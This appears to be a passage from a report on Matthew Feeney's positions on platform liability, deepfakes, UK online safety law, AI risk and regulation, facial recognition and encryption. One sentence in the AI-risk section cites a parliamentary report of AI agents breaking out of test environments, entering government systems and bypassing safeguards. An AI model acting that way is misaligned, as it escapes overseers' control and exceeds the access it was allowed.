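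By 2020 many Republicans wanted to weaken Section 230 because they believed that the big platforms suppressed conservatives. Some argued that a company that took sides should lose its protection. The statute contains no such condition, but in 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed one that would have required the largest platforms to prove their political neutrality to the Federal Trade Commission every two years.

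Feeney first disputed the evidence of bias. PragerU, a conservative video producer, had sued YouTube for hiding some of its videos from users who turned on a filter for mature content. The filter blocked 12 percent of PragerU's videos, but 71 percent of those from the left-wing Young Turks and 54 percent of those from *The Daily Show*. These figures, from a technology trade group, make it hard to believe that YouTube had singled out PragerU. They do not prove that the filter was neutral, because some channels may have shown more swearing or violence than others.

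His better argument did not depend on the evidence. In *Leave Section 230 Alone*, Feeney (2020) wrote that a private website, like a newspaper or a synagogue, may decide whom to admit. A site required to carry all legal speech would have to carry beheading videos, pornography and spam, which few conservatives wanted. Anyone who disliked Facebook's choices could join a competitor or start one.

This argument holds even when an owner is biased. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter and renamed it X, changed its algorithm to promote his own posts, according to Just Security. On Feeney's view, Musk was entitled to do this and users could leave. Feeney's confidence in competition is harder to share, because users who leave a large network leave behind the people on it.

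The best reply to Feeney concerns responsibility more than neutrality. *Sunset and Renew*, by Stanger, Lanier and Tang, would replace Section 230 with a law that protects human speech but not the algorithms that make it spread. Feeney had defended Section 230 on the grounds of personal responsibility, with users answering for what they post. But if a company's software picks out a dangerous video and shows it to a million children, the company has acted too, and the same principle suggests that it should answer for that.

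Feeney could say that arranging posts is an editorial choice, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court largely took that view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which platforms challenged state laws that dictated how they moderated content (Dawood, 2025). But this defence makes it harder for platforms to rely on Section 230, which covers only what other people say. Weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and allowed a mother to sue over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, to whom the app had recommended a video of a choking "challenge".

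Feeney's warning about caution still applies, because search engines and small forums also rank what they show. Congress could limit the damage by removing protection only for narrow categories of harm. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*, updated in October 2025, lists one such bipartisan bill, aimed at platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material.

### Deepfakes

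Deepfakes are realistic but false video, images or audio of a person, made with AI. When Feeney wrote about them, the usual method paired a program that produced fakes with one that tried to detect them, and each improved by learning from the other.

In *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve*, a paper for the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project, Feeney (2021) argued that people had used fake images to deceive the public before deepfakes existed. In 1950 allies of Senator Joseph McCarthy circulated a fake photograph of an opponent, Millard Tydings, with the leader of the American Communist Party, and Tydings lost his seat. Deepfakes also had good uses. The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary about gay people fleeing persecution, used them to disguise their subjects' faces. Feeney argued that broad laws could prevent such work, so lawmakers should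 target specific harms.

His example of what to avoid was a congressional bill that would have required people who made deepfakes to label them as altered. Honest film-makers and satirists would comply and spoil the illusion, while anyone trying to rig an election would remove the label.

Bobby Chesney, a law professor who had written an influential early article on deepfakes with Danielle Citron, debated the paper with him that month. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 168*, Chesney suggested that deepfakes might be different from earlier fakes because good ones could fool the eye and ear, almost anyone would soon be able to make them, and social media would spread them to people already inclined to believe them. The second point has proved especially accurate, since faking a photograph took some skill in 1950 and a teenager can now do it on a phone.

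California had banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates, such as a fake video of one taking a bribe, within 60 days of an election, and Texas had a similar 30-day ban. Feeney thought both laws violated the First Amendment, which gives political speech its strongest protection. Texas's law, unlike California's, did not exempt satire. He also expected broadcasters to reject even lawful advertisements to avoid being sued. He preferred to rely on existing law, such as defamation, and on journalists and platforms to expose fakes.

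Even if the candidate won a defamation case, the verdict would come too late to affect the election. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden told New Hampshire voters that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November, according to the Freedom Forum's *Are Deepfakes Protected by the First Amendment?* Federal regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million under existing caller identification rules, but not until September, and a jury later acquitted him of state charges.

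A special law would also struggle to stop the bribe video in time. A judge would have to order its removal within hours, and such a rushed decision might suppress a genuine recording. Politicians already have reason to call real footage fake, which Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend". *Destined to Deceive*, a Michigan Law Review note, defends election laws and proposes making creators and publishers liable for foreseeable harm. That might deter a campaign or a broadcaster with money to lose, but probably not an anonymous account abroad. Feeney's objection to the bans is sound, though his alternative would do little to help the candidate. A narrow law against lying about when, where or how to vote would at least cover the robocalls without restricting satire.

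Feeney predicted in the debate that election laws would not last long once someone challenged them. He has been at least partly right. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a newer California law, and an opinion article in Reason reported that a Texas appeals court had found the state's law unconstitutional.

He was much more willing to see laws against sexual deepfakes, which cause serious harm and contribute little to public debate. He praised a 2019 Virginia law that banned making or sharing such images to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" someone and exempted internet providers from liability. If a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends it to her with threats, the law plainly applies. If he shares it with friends as a joke, he could deny that he meant to harass her, and if he keeps it to himself, the law may not apply. The Regulatory Review's *Reckoning With the Rise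 of Deepfakes* summarises an argument by Clare McGlynn and Rüya Toparlak that making the image is wrong in itself, even if the victim never learns of it. A law based on consent would deal with the shared joke better than one based on the sender's motive.

Removing the picture is a separate problem. Feeney cited research showing that 94 percent of deepfake pornography was on websites devoted to it, and he admitted that the operators of such sites had no interest in detection tools. The victim could sue the person who posted the picture, if she could find him, but Section 230 would usually protect the site. Chesney and Citron had proposed that platforms keep this protection only if they took reasonable steps against illegal material. Feeney objected that nobody knew what "reasonable steps" meant and that large companies would help write the definition. Chesney said in the debate that Feeney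 might persuade him, but that a site should not be able to ignore reports of illegal content.

Congress has since moved towards Chesney's position. Feeney had expected the states to take the lead and thought a comprehensive federal law unlikely. The Take It Down Act of 2025, though not comprehensive, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law gives victims a remedy that Feeney's approach lacked, but it also gives platforms a reason to remove lawful pictures when someone complains, which was his objection to the European rules.

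## The Centre for Policy Studies and Big Brother Watch

Feeney joined the Centre for Policy Studies between July 2021, when he was still a director at Cato, and September 2022, when the CPS published the earliest of his papers found for this report. Britain has no First Amendment and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so he had to show that a law was a bad idea rather than argue that it was unconstitutional, as he could in Washington. He also had to persuade his own side, because the Conservatives were in power until July 2024 and the first bill he opposed was theirs.

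### The Online Safety Bill

The bill grew out of a 2019 white paper on "online harms", a term with no settled definition. The white paper named 23 harms and left the list open, according to the Bennett School's *Policy Brief Online Safety Bill* (2022). They included crimes such as terrorism and child abuse, as well as bullying and disinformation, which are often legal.

As it stood in the summer of 2022, the bill would have required online services to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful content. It would also have required the largest platforms to say how they treated legal content that ministers considered harmful to adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have enforced these rules with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

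Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, said that the bill would protect children and vulnerable adults and did nothing to limit free speech. In *The hidden harms in the Online Safety Bill*, the former Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption (2022) replied that this was only technically true, because the state would not censor anyone directly but would make opaque and intrusive demands of the companies.

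In *A censor's charter?*, Feeney (2022) sided with Sumption, arguing that the bill as drafted was likely to do far more harm than good and that the government should scrap or seriously amend it. Index on Censorship's *The Problems With The Duty of Care* (2021) explains how a safety law could lead to the censorship his title refers to. The largest possible fine would have been $8.5 billion for Facebook and $18.2 billion for Google. A company usually pays nothing for deleting a lawful post, so it will delete when in doubt, as Feeney had argued in his defence of Section 230.

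Index wanted the bill to cover only content that was already illegal, and it credited the idea to an earlier CPS paper, *Safety without Censorship*. Feeney was still at Cato then, so the CPS had a position on the bill before he arrived. He probably found that position easy to accept, having argued at Reason in 2013 that existing law was enough.

Two days after his paper appeared, a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts on depression, self-harm or suicide, and algorithms had sent her some material she never asked for. Few of those posts would have been illegal, so a law confined to illegal content would have left most of them online.

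The government was already reconsidering the bill when Feeney wrote, because Liz Truss had become prime minister three weeks earlier. In November 2022, under Rishi Sunak, ministers dropped the duty on legal content harmful to adults. The largest platforms must instead offer adults tools to filter some of it out. Many critics had called for the duty to be dropped, and there is no evidence that Feeney's paper in particular led to the change. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 with its duties on illegal content and on children in place.

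Since July 2025, services that allow pornography, or posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, have had to use age checks to keep children from seeing them. Adults may have to show a document, a bank card or their face to see lawful material. That is a real loss of privacy, and Feeney's side deserves credit for worrying about over-broad rules. But the duties to protect children cover the kind of post that Molly Russell saw, which the CPS's alternative mostly would not have covered.

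The Act also lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to look for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. A service with end-to-end encryption cannot read the messages it carries, because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt them. To comply, it would have to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, or give up the encryption.

In September 2023 a minister told Parliament that Ofcom would require this only where it was technically feasible. Newspapers reported a U-turn, but the power stayed in the Act. Index on Censorship's *An attack on encryption unprecedented in any democracy* disputed those reports, arguing that ministers' actions did not match what officials were telling journalists.

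### AI and the risk of extinction

ChatGPT came out two months after Feeney's paper on the bill, and his next two known papers for the CPS were about AI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Feeney replied in an article for CapX, the CPS's comment site, which Property Chronicle (2023) reprinted as *There's more to AI than "killing all humans"*. He thought such claims were worth taking seriously but did not justify pausing research or hampering innovation. He described AI's potential to cause mass casualties as "currently theoretical".

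His main complaint was that the statement was too vague to be useful, and he invented two people to show why. "Pessimistic Peter" puts the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 50 percent and wants the world to spend a tenth of its output, about $10 trillion a year, on preventing nuclear war. He expects human-level AI within a few years and wants licences for developers and long prison sentences for anyone who builds it underground. "Cautious Catherine" puts the nuclear risk at 0.5 percent and would spend $1 trillion. She considers extinction by AI unlikely and asks only for regular government audits of research labs. Both could sign the statement, so it doesn't help a lawmaker choose between prison sentences and audits.

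This is right, but a list of signatures cannot settle a policy. It can show that the worry extends beyond the Peters, which was news to many politicians in 2023.

Catherine's example is also a problem for Feeney's own argument. She would spend $1 trillion a year to guard against a nuclear war she thinks very unlikely, because the result would be so terrible. If that is reasonable, it isn't enough to say that an AI catastrophe is theoretical without saying how unlikely it is. Feeney asked worried people to state the nature of the threat, its likelihood and what they would pay to reduce it, and he asked the unworried to say what level of risk would change their minds. These were fair requests, but he did not give a figure himself.

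Feeney (2023) returned to the subject in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October, three weeks before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper challenged the most common fears about AI and looked for rules that would support safe use and reassure the public without stifling innovation. In the CPS's blunter announcement of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Coupland (2023) called science-fiction stories about AI's destructive power "overblown" and presented the summit as a chance for Britain to lead on regulation while showing it was open to the industry.

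Feeney was blunter on Bluesky too. When a London cinema dropped a film written by AI after a backlash, he looked forward to the day people would see such headlines as "misguided luddite nonsense". He also compared keeping AI out of schools to banning calculators in class while knowing children will use them for homework.

Events since then have made "theoretical" harder to defend, although AI has not caused mass casualties. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

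### Who should regulate AI

The government's approach in 2023 was close to what a think tank that favours light regulation would want. It planned no general AI law or new AI regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that ministers told existing regulators to govern the uses of AI and did not regulate the underlying technology. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in lending. After ChatGPT's release, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of the most advanced models, but unlike the EU it did not regulate their development.

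The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, objected in July 2023 that this left "significant gaps", as Computer Weekly reported in *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Some uses of AI, such as recruitment, have no regulator of their own in Britain. If software rejects a job application, the applicant must first find out that software made the decision, and then rely on general data protection and equality law.

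Under the general law, the applicant has to discover the problem, prove it and pay for the case. A supporter of the government could say that this law covers such cases and that a new regulator would mostly add cost. That may be true of a large employer that keeps good records, but it is less convincing for the applicant.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that, as of December 2026, Britain still has no law on the development of the most advanced AI models, and that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected one because it could cut the country off from the newest models. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government has nevertheless proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and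 test their products.

Feeney's most specific proposals on AI concern deepfakes. In *Facing Fakes*, published three weeks before the July 2024 general election, he advised the government to update existing laws instead of writing new ones for the technology. He argued that the law should "police the content", whatever tool produced it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK General Election*, he meant the laws on false claims, hate speech, harassment, blackmail and fraud. He opposed the outright bans that campaigns such as ControlAI wanted, arguing that lawmakers would struggle to define a deepfake and that a ban would miss harmful fakes made without AI.

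One of his examples was a video in which Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, appeared to call his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman". British election law already forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct if their purpose is to affect the result. A court could apply that rule to a deepfake, a doctored photograph or a lie in a leaflet without having to decide which of them counts as AI.

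Like defamation law in America, the rule works too slowly to help during a campaign. Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, broke it in his leaflets for the May 2010 election, and an election court did not remove him until November.

Feeney thought harmful deepfakes would spread whatever Parliament did, because they were cheap to make, detection was poor and British law could not reach people abroad. He therefore wanted the government to build on the work of the AI Safety Institute by setting up a taskforce with companies and academics, sponsoring contests to improve detection and supporting watermarks, though he doubted that watermarks would stop foreign interference. These proposals called for government money and expertise but no power to remove content. They still gave the state a larger role than he had proposed in America in 2021, when he left most of the work of exposing fakes to journalists and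 platforms.

### Facial recognition in Britain

No article by Feeney from his years at the CPS has turned up about British facial recognition. This is surprising, because he had written detailed rules for the American police and Britain needed rules too.

British police use facial recognition under their own policies, and no Act of Parliament deals with it specifically (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station and told him he was wanted, because the software had matched him to the wrong person. He was on his way home from a shift with a charity that steers teenagers away from knife crime.

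The cameras at London Bridge used live facial recognition, and a law would matter most for the watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place cameras.

According to Computer Weekly, those who had asked for new law on biometrics by 2023 included a House of Lords inquiry, a former biometrics commissioner, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and an independent legal review. A Commons committee had wanted a moratorium on live facial recognition as early as 2019. The government insisted that a "comprehensive framework" already existed.

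Feeney's American proposals would have put him on the side of the critics. His limits on whom the police could search for would shorten a British watchlist, but they would not have ruled out a mistake like the one Thompson suffered, because he only had to resemble someone on the list. A good law would also need to specify how officers must check a match before they stop anyone.

Ministers have since changed their minds about the need for legislation. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Police Reform Bill with a legal framework for facial recognition, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The framework is to set out when police may use the technology.

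### Encryption and police access to data

At Big Brother Watch, Feeney returned to the subject of state surveillance. In his first week, in January 2025, he wrote that civil liberties in Britain were "unfortunately in a sorry state". Most of his known arguments from his time there are in short Bluesky posts, where he gives his opinions more fully than his reasons.

On 21 January, Feeney responded to the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, who had compared encrypted messages to a locked house and said that the public would not accept it if police with a warrant could not get in. Feeney answered that people would object if letting the police in also helped criminals and foreign adversaries to steal house keys and PIN codes. His point was that a weakness in an encrypted service affects everyone who uses it, not just the person named in a warrant.

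That is a good reply to demands for a general way into encrypted messages, but it doesn't show that police should never read them, because police can sometimes hack or seize a particular suspect's phone without weakening the security of anyone else's. This costs more and does not always work, and child abuse investigators have reason to find it frustrating.

The argument faced a large test within weeks. The Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data belonging to users anywhere in the world. Human Rights Watch's *UK encryption order threatens global privacy rights* (2025) explains that the order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to data such as device backups. Apple holds a key to ordinary backups and can hand over their contents when the law requires it. But only the user's devices hold the keys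 to data covered by Advanced Data Protection, so Apple could not obey the order without redesigning the system.

The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice makes a company build a means of access, but officials need a separate warrant or other authorisation to use it. Feeney reposted an explanation of this on the day the news broke, along with posts that called the order unprecedented. The warrant requirement is the fairest point in the government's favour, but it does not answer the objection about the keys. Once Apple had built a way in, a hostile state could look for it too, and would not be bound by the warrant requirement.

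Big Brother Watch's formal response came from its interim director, Rebecca Vincent, not from Feeney. In a statement published on 7 February, she called the order an attack on privacy that had no place in a democracy (Big Brother Watch, 2025). Apple then withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British customers. In a second statement, on 21 February, Big Brother Watch (2025) said these customers were less safe than they had been the day before.

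The dispute moved to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance and often sits in private. Big Brother Watch joined Index on Censorship and the Open Rights Group in asking for an open hearing, arguing that the case affected the privacy of millions of people (Big Brother Watch, *Privacy and free expression groups urge tribunal to make Apple encryption hearing public*, 2025). On 7 April the tribunal refused to keep the whole case secret (Index on Censorship, *UK court rejects Home Office bid to hear Apple encryption case in secret*, 2025). Feeney commented that the tribunal "did not buy the government's national security arguments". However, the ruling released only the bare details of the case and did not decide whether the order was lawful.

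In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order, this time limited to British users. Those users would still face the problem that Feeney had described.

He also followed the law on police searches of devices. In June 2025 he pointed out that the government wanted to amend the Crime and Policing Bill with the "explicit intent" of reaching information on foreign servers and two-factor authentication codes, which are one-off login codes. An officer with a seized phone could use a code sent to it by text message to open the owner's online account, which might hold thousands of photographs that are not on the phone. Searching one phone could therefore expose years of someone's life, a danger Feeney had warned of at American airports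 in 2018. In September 2025 he reposted news that Michigan's highest court had required warrants for phones to specify what police may look for.

Digital identity became a major campaign for Big Brother Watch after the government announced a national scheme in September 2025, but no argument by Feeney himself on the subject has been found.

On 3 October 2025, when Feeney reposted a warning from the messaging service Signal about an EU proposal to scan private messages, his Bluesky profile still listed his job as advocacy manager. By June 2026 he was no longer on Big Brother Watch's team page, so he probably left between those dates. Searches have not found a later job.
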